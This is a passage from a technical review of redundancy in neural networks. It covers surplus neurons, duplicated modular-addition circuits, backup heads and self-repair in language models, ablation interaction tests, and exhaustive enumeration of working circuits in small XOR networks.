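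Doubling the width of an untrained network doubles the expected number of both surplus and non-surplus neurons. The final version compares trained networks with this baseline and finds that the number of surplus neurons tended to more than double. The number of other neurons also grew, but tended to less than double. So the wider networks used more neurons, but a smaller share of them.

Later work shows that the surplus depends on the training method as well as the width. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to do modular addition, a task explained below. They used the optimiser Adam with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size. When they rescaled the gradients so that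 every neuron received a training signal of the same size, no neuron ended up nearly unused, but test accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

Their measure of how many neurons take part is the effective neuron count:

effective neuron count = (sum of the outgoing weight sizes)² / (sum of their squares)

The count equals the number of neurons if all have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. In layers of 256 neurons, the count was 154 under ordinary training and 254 with equal signals. In layers of 2,048 neurons, it was 332 and 2,046. Making the layer eight times as wide therefore roughly doubled the count under ordinary training and multiplied it by about eight with equal signals.

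Casper and colleagues had also compared optimisers and found that the overall trends held, but they used small networks without weight decay, and weight decay is one of the main causes of unused neurons in the newer experiments. The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Sager and colleagues found that 24% of MLP neurons were nearly unused under Adam with the same form of weight decay, but only 0.9% under AdamW, a common variant that applies the decay separately from the gradient.

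Having fewer unused neurons didn't make these networks more fragile. The researchers repeatedly deleted whichever neuron would lower accuracy the most. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the ordinary network and after 61 in the one with equal signals. When they instead deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the ordinary network did better. It stayed above 90% accuracy until it had lost 62% of its neurons, compared with 20% for the other network. Which network is more redundant therefore depends on whether redundancy means being able to shrink the network or being able to withstand damage.

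The network with equal signals also scored higher under random deletion, the kind of test that Casper and colleagues used for removability. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network contains unused neurons, because it may instead have many working neurons that share the task.

### The same algorithm at several frequencies

Whole circuits can also be duplicated. The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. On a clock face, n is 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for n = 113.

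The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Later layers combine the positions of the two inputs, a and b, into the angle for a + b. Each candidate answer c then receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network did this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. For example, 44 of these followed frequency 14 and affected the output almost entirely through waves of that frequency. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), earlier studies of modular addition all reported disjoint circuits for different frequencies.

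A correlation test could easily miss this kind of duplication. Two cosine waves with different frequencies have zero correlation over the full set of numbers, unless the frequencies add up to n, in which case the waves are the same. Neurons from two circuits can therefore look unrelated even though the circuits run the same algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) shows the similarity by relabelling the inputs. When the modulus n is 59, a neuron of frequency 17 responds to the inputs 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on exactly as a neuron of frequency 1 responds to 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. This works because 17 × 7 = 119, which has a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. The comparison can succeed only if someone first suspects the right relabelling.

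### Spare copies or joint work

These circuits separate the correct answer from the wrong ones much better together than any one does alone, so they are not just spare copies. In an ideal network, one frequency is enough to identify the correct answer, but only by a small margin. With n = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/59), or about 0.994, so any noise larger than the gap of 0.006 could produce a mistake. Three copies at the same frequency would only triple the gap, to 0.017. Three different frequencies widen it much more, because an answer that almost ties at one frequency usually scores badly at another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.94, a gap of 1.06.

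McCracken and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a network adds up m waves of equal size, with frequencies chosen at random, then the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where δ and ρ are between 0 and 1. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough when n = 59 and seven when n = 4,999. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, and the number that trained networks learned grew in the same way. Networks with only one frequency do occur, but rarely.

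Those frequencies, 3, 17 and 44, come from a real network that *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined. The network used a variant of the algorithm that averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. When the two points lie almost opposite each other, their average falls near the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to determine. This happens for different pairs of numbers at each frequency.

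The researchers kept some of the circles in the network's number representations and discarded the rest. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Three circles gave 91.4% in one measurement and 99.7% in another, and all six gave 100%. The three circles that the network relied on least gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction, in which several imperfect versions of an algorithm compensate for one another's errors.

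When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from their network's output, the loss (the error measure that training minimises) rose significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. All five therefore contribute, but they may not all be necessary for correct answers, because the intact network's loss was only about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and could rise a hundredfold without causing a wrong answer.

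Sager and colleagues studied networks that added numbers modulo 31, for which there are 15 possible frequencies. They ranked the frequencies by the strength of the corresponding input weights, then measured accuracy when they kept only the strongest few and when they removed those few.

| Test accuracy with the strongest frequencies kept or removed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
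| Ordinary training, kept | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Ordinary training, removed | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Equal training signals, kept | 14% | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% |
| Equal training signals, removed | 91% | 73% | 46% | 23% | 10% |

These frequencies are not spare copies, since the two strongest give only 23% accuracy by themselves in the ordinary network. The eight strongest give 97%, but the other seven give 6%, so this ranking doesn't divide the network into two parts that each work. The network does have some redundancy in the sense that it can lose parts and still mostly work, as it gets 83% of answers right without its two strongest frequencies. Whether a subset counts as a working circuit depends heavily on the tolerance.

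Some groups of neurons are more dispensable than others. McCracken and colleagues deleted neurons group by group in a network that added modulo 91. Two groups, of four neurons each, could be deleted entirely with little effect on accuracy. Neurons in these groups combined several related frequencies, whereas each neuron in the other groups mostly followed a single frequency.

Adding neurons to a layer doesn't necessarily add copies of the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues report that layers with more neurons tended to learn fewer frequencies, so the extra neurons must go unused or join existing groups. They don't fully understand how training settings affect the number of frequencies, and researchers don't yet know how many neurons a frequency needs.

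### Similar neurons and interchangeable neurons

Even a correlation very close to 1 doesn't guarantee that one neuron can replace another. Take the pair with outgoing weights of 100.5 and −99.5, and suppose that the second neuron's activation is u + e instead of u, where e is an unrelated signal with 1% of the amplitude of u. The correlation between the two neurons is 0.99995. Their joint contribution is

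100.5u − 99.5(u + e) = u − 99.5e

so the tiny difference between the neurons accounts for about half of the variance in what they contribute. Merging them as duplicates would discard it. PCA with a loose tolerance would make the same mistake, because it ignores directions in which activations vary little, however strongly later layers amplify them. A safe test has to take the outgoing weights into account, or check the network's output after the merger.

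Neurons with low correlations can still do the same job. Casper and colleagues describe a dataset in which the label and the first input bit both equal the parity of the remaining N bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One neuron that copies the first bit can produce the label, and so can a group of 2^N neurons that each detect one pattern of the remaining bits.

A network could contain both mechanisms. With N = 10 and all patterns equally common, each of the 1,024 detectors has a correlation of only about 0.03 in absolute value with the copying neuron. But the sum of the 512 detectors for odd patterns matches the copying neuron exactly, so either mechanism could replace the other on this dataset. Changing only the first bit would make their outputs differ.

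## Testing for redundancy by removing neurons singly and in groups

Comparing activations can miss redundancy between two neurons that activate differently but do the same job. An experimenter can instead remove neurons and measure how the output changes. The simplest procedure is to remove one neuron at a time and list those whose removal changes the output. But if two neurons can each do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears on the list.

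### Causes that hide each other

Removing neurons one at a time is a version of the but-for test from law and philosophy, under which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example to show how the test fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, so according to the test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock then has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

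Overdetermination and preemption can both occur in a network. In overdetermination, two neurons may each push a third close to its maximum, so removing either one alone barely changes the third. A backup head is a preempted cause, like Billy's late rock. Mueller writes that removing parts one at a time would reveal the main cause but not its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, since a perfect backup would hide the main cause as well.

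In 2024, Mueller knew of preemption in large language models but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of parts that do similar things usually add together, so removing any one of them has a visible effect.

The but-for test also depends on what could have happened instead. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, the test counts Julie as a cause of Bob's death, but not Jane. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, the test counts neither of them, because two half doses would still have killed him. For a neuron, the alternatives are the values the experimenter might substitute for its activation.

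### Measuring an interaction

To find causes that hide each other, an experimenter has to remove neurons together as well as separately. Let the margin be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its main rival, and let Δ(S) be the fall in the margin after removing a set of neurons S. The interaction between neurons i and j is

I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

Suppose the margin is 4 and removing both neurons reduces it to 0. The table gives three ways this could happen. Its last two columns describe the opposite experiment, which starts from a corrupted run where both neurons have the wrong values and the margin is 0. The experimenter then restores one neuron's normal activation and records how much the margin rises.

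| Structure | Loss without i | Loss without j | Loss without both | I(i,j) | Gain from restoring i | Gain from restoring j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron suffices | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both neurons are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Effects add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A positive interaction means that the neurons cover for each other. The first row matches the earlier example from Heimersheim and Nanda, in which single removals missed both nodes and single restorations found them. When both neurons are needed, single removals find them and single restorations miss them. Both experiments find neurons whose effects add up. If neither neuron feeds the other, restoring i while j stays removed gains Δ({i,j}) − Δ({j}), so the interaction is the gain from restoring i minus the loss from removing it.

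Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this contrast to sort the edges of a circuit. Edges found only by the removal search belong to AND gates, where every input is needed. Edges found only by the restoration search belong to OR gates, where one input is enough, and edges found by both belong to gates that add their inputs. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function. The two searches need comparable thresholds, because an additive edge that narrowly fails one search will be misclassified as part of an AND or OR gate.

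Most automated searches only remove edges from a clean run. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, such a search finds at most part of an OR gate, and gradient methods that estimate each edge's effect separately find none of it.

A negative interaction doesn't show that two neurons do separate jobs. If neuron i's only role is to feed neuron j, removing either one, or both, lowers the margin by the full 4. The choice of scale also matters. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the margin and another part of the network subtracts 1, for a margin of 3. Removing either neuron leaves 1, and removing both leaves −1. The interaction in margins is 0, but the answer changes only when both neurons are removed, so anyone who looks only at the answer may conclude that either neuron suffices.

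Testing neurons in pairs can also miss redundancy. If three neurons can each do the job alone, removing any two changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were the first well-documented case of preemption in a language model. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues examined how the eight strongest backups behaved before the removal and found that only four closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A comparison of activations in the intact network could therefore have missed half of these backups.

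They also removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model to see whether the effects would be similar. The effects were similar when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit was still missing something that the model could use.

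*The Hydra Effect* extended the finding to a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. The model's training didn't use dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backups. The 70% recovery mentioned earlier is for attention layers in the middle of the network, and not all of it came from backups. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. This accounted for almost all of the compensation at layer 23 of 32.

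In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from various models as they processed ordinary text. They call any compensation by later components "self-repair", and their account shows how it can occur without a backup. Suppose an early component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later one responds by subtracting 7. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no other component can replace the missing one.

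A third source of compensation is normalization. Before producing an output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that removing a head improved the prediction.

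Only backups are spare components, so it matters how much of the compensation comes from each source. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks down the compensation in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. After ten heads that retrieve the answer were removed, compensation totaled 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by a known group of heads accounted for 0.32 and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The 0.51 covers every component outside the known group, so it may include other suppressors as well as real backups.

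Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the name movers of GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't react, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which is a positive interaction.

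A completely dormant backup head is indistinguishable from an irrelevant head while the name movers are present. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head both with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect increases. This increase includes interactions of every order between the head and the removed group, so it would also reveal the third of three interchangeable neurons once the other two were removed.

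On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups. The best measure computed from the intact network scored 0.67. As a control, the researchers removed 16 other groups of three heads that did similar damage. The ranking then scored only 0.40, so it depends on which heads are missing. In twelve further tests on several mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. The method also needs a known group to remove first, so it suits preemption better than overdetermination, where no such group is known.

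A paper from October 2026 questions whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal). They then measured how much each of 81 later directions, including single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of these, the contribution closely followed a straight line with a slope reliably different from zero:

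contribution = own + γλ

If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat until the signal dropped below some level. But 52 of the 68 slopes were negative, meaning the contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. The paper calls such components counterweights and argues that removal only releases an opposition that already existed. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

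The slope alone doesn't show whether a component is redundant. When the signal is removed, λ is 0 and the component's contribution equals "own". If "own" is zero or negative, removing the signal has only reduced the component's opposition to the right answer. If it is positive, the component supports the right answer without the signal, as a backup does, even if it takes over gradually. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured seem to do this, since they contributed 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

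### Every subset of twelve neurons

The number of possible groups doubles with each neuron, but twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of selected groups in four small language models. The work responds to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. This shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 neurons were needed or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

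Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected twelve neurons per question, favouring those with large effects when set to zero. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin between the two answers by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and no pair interacted noticeably. Zeroing the same groups also lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and lowered it by 24% on ten new ones.

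When Yavuz replaced the twelve activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions. The model relied on this constant signal, but the neurons showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city, even though by the usual standards the group looks like it holds knowledge about capitals. As with Julie's poison, the conclusion depends on the alternative, here either zero or a value from another question.

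The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, the "bridge", and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept those that a model answered correctly by a large enough margin. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" An answer counts as flipped if the model now prefers the bridge (here, Simba) to the right answer (Scar).

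| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range | 1–6 neurons | 1–8 neurons | 1–7 neurons |
| Smallest flipping subset, median | 4 neurons | 2 neurons | 2 neurons |
| Flipped chains with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

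Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

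The results also call for caution because the models are small and the patching affected only the last position in the prompt. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin without checking what text the model would generate. Part of the effect also came from disruption alone, since patching in activations from an unrelated chain lowered the margin by about 85 to 92%.

### Changing an answer and computing it

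Yavuz describes a successful group intervention as proof that one sufficient intervention exists, and doesn't claim to have found complete circuits. However, the disjoint subsets look like evidence that the network contains two copies of a mechanism. Because the title is a question about whether neuron circuits are unique, a reader could easily take two disjoint flipping sets as proof that the circuits are not unique.

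A network can have disjoint sets of neurons whose removal changes the answer even if it has no redundancy. In the network with two identical neurons, a and b, the only working circuit at threshold 1.5 is {a, b}, so removing either {a} or {b} changes the answer. At threshold 0.5, the network is redundant because either neuron works alone, but it has no such disjoint sets because the answer changes only when both neurons are removed.

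The same reasoning applies to the language models. Suppose A and B are disjoint sets of neurons, and patching either one changes the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". While A is patched, B's neurons can still work normally, but the model gives the wrong answer anyway. So B doesn't make up for the loss of A, and likewise A doesn't make up for the loss of B. If B were a spare copy of A, we would expect patching A to have little effect.

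This argument is weaker for patching than for removal. Patching the twelve neurons raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. A second copy might still have been working in B but been outweighed by the stronger push towards "Simba". So the experiment doesn't rule out copies, but it isn't evidence for them either.

The patched neurons also don't compute "Simba" by themselves. Their activations, like that of the neuron in the Nobel example, depend on earlier computation, in this case from a run on the simpler question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that, in general, patching can identify components that can be used to control a behaviour, but doesn't show whether they are necessary for it or are the only ones that can control it.

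The interactions also suggest that the neurons are not backups for one another. If they were, patching several together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Yavuz found a smaller effect, typically about 80% of the sum. However, the selection favoured neurons with large individual effects and would have missed a dormant backup, so the network may have backups outside the chosen twelve.

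When the effects of neurons simply add, disjoint flipping sets can exist without any copies. Suppose each of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 4.5, patching any five flips the answer, so many pairs of flipping sets are disjoint. Preserving the answer requires keeping at least eight neurons at their normal values, and two groups of eight can't be disjoint among twelve neurons. If the margin is 8.5, flipping the answer requires patching nine neurons, so no two flipping sets are disjoint. But keeping any four neurons normal now preserves the answer, and the twelve can be divided into three separate groups of four.

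When effects are additive and all push the same way, a network can't have both disjoint flipping sets and disjoint preserving sets among the same neurons. Two disjoint flipping sets require a total effect of more than twice the margin, while two disjoint preserving sets require a total effect of at most twice the margin. This may be why Yavuz found disjoint flipping sets mostly at low confidence. A small margin makes it easier for removing either of two separate sets to flip the answer, but it also means the network can lose fewer neurons before its answer changes.

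Additive effects don't explain every case. In the seven chains that Yavuz tested in all three models, the median effect of the full group was about 1.8 times the margin in both Llama and Gemma. At most three of the seven could therefore have exceeded twice the margin, yet four had disjoint flipping sets in Llama and five in Gemma. Joint effects tend to fall short of the sum of the separate effects, which could explain the extra cases, because two sets can then each flip the answer even if their combined effect is less than twice the margin.

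The same 4,096 measurements could test redundancy more directly. The test is whether the twelve neurons can be divided into two groups such that patching either group alone leaves the answer unchanged but patching both flips it. If so, each group can preserve the answer without the other. This wouldn't prove that the groups are copies, since the additive example with a margin of 8.5 also passes the test.

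### Breaking sets and working circuits

These examples illustrate a general relationship between breaking sets and working circuits. A set of parts is a breaking set if removing it makes the behaviour fail, which means the remaining parts are not a working circuit. If adding parts to a working circuit never stops it working, then every breaking set shares at least one part with every working circuit.

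To see why, suppose a breaking set S shared nothing with some working circuit C. Removing S would leave all of C in place. Since C works alone and extra parts can't harm it, the remainder would work, so S would not be a breaking set.

Conversely, a set that shares a part with every working circuit is always a breaking set, and this requires no assumption.

Under this condition, the minimal circuits determine the minimal breaking sets and vice versa. The table gives four small cases.

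| What the network needs | Minimal working circuits | Minimal breaking sets |
|---|---|---|
| Either a or b | {a}, {b} | {a, b} |
| Both a and b | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| Any two of a, b and c | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| Both a and b, or both c and d | {a, b}, {c, d} | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} |

In the last network, {a, c} and {b, d} are disjoint breaking sets, and the two working circuits are also disjoint. A redundant network can therefore have disjoint breaking sets, but they don't prove that it is redundant. They only imply that every working circuit has at least two parts, because it needs one from each set. If two working circuits are disjoint, no single removal can break the behaviour.

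Chen, Yang and colleagues derive the same pattern for gates. The smallest set of edges that reproduces the behaviour includes every input to each AND gate but only one to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every input to each OR gate but only one to each AND gate.

Real networks can violate the condition because some of their parts reduce the margin in favor of the right answer. Suppose the answer is right whenever this margin is positive, and p adds 3 to it, q subtracts 2 and r adds 1. The full margin is 2, and removing p lowers it to −1, so {p} is a breaking set. Removing q as well raises the margin to 1, which makes the answer right again. The circuit {r} therefore works alone, even though it shares no parts with the breaking set {p}.

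GPT-2 small has parts like q. Wang and colleagues found two "negative name movers" in it, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Blocking their direct influence on the output raised the margin considerably. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe often oppose the right verdict in normal operation.

Opposition between components may be widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Their interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the layer before it. GPT-2, which has opposing heads, was one of the two families without this pattern between layers. Normalization can also violate the condition, because removing one part amplifies the others.

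The condition fails if removing some set of neurons flips the answer but removing a larger set that contains it doesn't. With twelve neurons, an experimenter can check for every such case. Yavuz allowed for the condition to fail. An early version of the analysis called a flipping set minimal if no single neuron could be left out of it, but the final version tests every smaller subset. A complete check is impossible in a whole language model. Where the condition fails, the experimenter can't tell from the breaking sets which circuits work, and has to run the candidate circuits directly.

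## Listing every working circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, an experimenter can test every candidate circuit and list all the ones that work, whereas a search algorithm might miss some. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate circuit in networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when its two input bits differ.

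### From circuits to interpretations

The XOR network has 18 edges: six from the inputs to the first hidden layer, nine between the hidden layers and three to the output. Keeping or deleting each edge gives 2^18 = 262,144 possible subsets. The researchers ran each subset by itself on the four possible inputs and found 85 with a circuit error of zero, meaning that they gave the same answer as the full network every time.

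The researchers tested all four possible inputs, so the result can't depend on which ones they sampled. But there are only 16 functions of two bits, so a circuit that gave random answers would match all four correct answers one time in 16. With this many candidates, some of the 85 circuits may have passed by chance.

The second step was to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. A gate outputs 0 or 1, but a neuron's activation can take any value in a range, so the interpreter has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. A gate is consistent with the neuron if it gives the right output for every combination of inputs that the neuron receives. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

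The number is so large because the choices for separate neurons multiply. Suppose a neuron's activations on the four inputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The threshold between low and high can go in three places, and either side can stand for "true", so the neuron has six possible readings. Not every combination of readings fits together, but six neurons with only three compatible readings each would allow 729 interpretations. Some of these would differ only in notation, as with the neuron that computes AND or NAND depending on what "active" means, and we can't tell from the total how many.

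Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise on a second XOR network. It had fewer working circuits (59) but more interpretations (114,230, or about 1,936 per circuit). Having fewer working circuits therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is closer to having a unique interpretation.

### From algorithms to locations

The reverse strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that hold its intermediate variables. Each candidate match between variables and neurons is scored by its interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of base–source input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the intermediate values from the source input replace those from the base input in both. With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs.

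A hand-built XOR network in *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, is small enough to score by hand. It has a single hidden layer. Neuron h1 copies the first input, x1, and h2 copies the second, x2, while h3 is on only when both inputs are 1. The network outputs 1 when

h1 + h2 − 2h3 > 0.5

The post describes two ways to read this network. In the first, h1 − h3 means "x1 but not x2", h2 − h3 means "x2 but not x1", and the output neuron computes OR. In the second, 1 − h3 means "not both", h1 + h2 − h3 means "at least one", and the output neuron computes AND. The post treats both readings as correct and concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective.

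Interchange interventions give a less even result. For the second reading, we can place "not both" in h3 and "at least one" in the pair {h1, h2}. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h3 from the source switches it on, so the sum falls from 1 to −1 and the output changes from 1 to 0. The algorithm also gives 0, because "not both" is now false. The network and the algorithm also match on the other 15 base-source pairs, and on all 16 when we swap {h1, h2} instead.

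Under the first reading, some part of the network must represent "x1 but not x2". Copying the neuron h1 from the source to the base gives the right result for only 13 of the 16 pairs. For example, with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h1 makes the network output 1, but the algorithm outputs 0 because "x1 but not x2" is false for the source. No other group of whole neurons matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs either. But if we copy the difference h1 − h3 from the source while holding h2 − h3 fixed, all 16 pairs match, because the output depends only on the sum of the two differences.

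Whether one or two algorithms fit this network therefore depends on whether a variable has to occupy whole neurons or can be a direction in activation space. The network has only one minimal circuit, made of its seven edges with nonzero weights, and both algorithms describe it, so finding the circuit doesn't settle the question.

Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings between the neurons of their trained XOR network and two algorithms. They counted only minimal mappings, so none of the 159 is just another mapping with surplus neurons added. They tested 56 formulas in the second network, and four aligned.

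### What the totals count

The 85 working circuits include some that contain others on the list. If the network had one minimal circuit and seven edges that never mattered, 128 circuits would work, so the total doesn't show that there is more than one minimal circuit.

The same caution applies to a network that Méloux and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They found 3,209 working circuits, which shows that long lists of working circuits are not limited to logical functions. But adding any subset of twelve optional edges to a single minimal circuit would produce even more, 4,096. If the images had the usual 784 pixels, the search can't have covered the whole network, because a single neuron that receives every pixel has 2^784 subsets of incoming edges.

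Counting only minimal circuits would reduce each of the totals of 85, 59 and 3,209 if any circuit on that list contained another. The interpretation totals would then fall too, probably by a larger proportion, because larger circuits have more neurons to interpret. The 159 mappings would remain because they are already minimal, and the four aligned formulas would also remain.

In experiments on networks of other sizes, the researchers skipped the densest candidates, those with a sparsity below 0.3. This cut-off removes many padded circuits, but it can also remove a minimal circuit that happens to be dense. In the extreme case of the two-neuron network with a threshold of 1.5, the only working circuit is the full network, so a search with this cut-off would find none. The search of the second XOR network had no such cut-off, so its count of 59 circuits is not directly comparable with counts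 from the experiments on size.

The total also depends on whether a candidate is a choice of neurons, edges or both. The main XOR network has 64 subsets of hidden neurons and 262,144 subsets of edges. Choosing neurons and then edges between them gives 350,951 candidates, more than the number of edge subsets because a candidate can keep a neuron without any of its edges. Many of these candidates compute the same thing. For example, if a working circuit omits a neuron in the first hidden layer, we can add that neuron back with any subset of its two incoming edges and no outgoing ones. This gives four more candidates with identical outputs.

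### Choosing among the circuits that work

The 2026 blog series "Which Circuit is it?" starts from such a list and tries to find the best circuit on it. The experimenters trained an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each, and again found several circuits with perfect accuracy. They grouped circuits that kept the same neurons and represented each group by the circuit with the most edges.

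The experimenters first compared outputs on inputs other than the four corners. They added noise to the inputs and scaled some of them up, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10). Two candidates, numbered 34 and 44, did better than the rest, but neither was clearly better than the other. They then trained a second network with almost no noise in its training data. The tests showed larger differences between its circuits, but the rankings conflicted, because one circuit did better with noise and another with scaled inputs. A network trained only on four points can behave almost arbitrarily between and beyond them, so it's not obvious that a good circuit should match it there.

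The third entry, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, tests circuits by changing the activation of a neuron in the full network. If the neuron belongs to the circuit, the test makes the same change there and checks whether the outputs of the circuit and the full network change together. If the neuron lies outside the circuit, the test checks whether the full network's output stays the same.

| Neuron changed | To a value in its normal range | To an extreme value |
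|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Circuit 34 tracks the network slightly better than 44 | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Both leading circuits pass | Every circuit fails |

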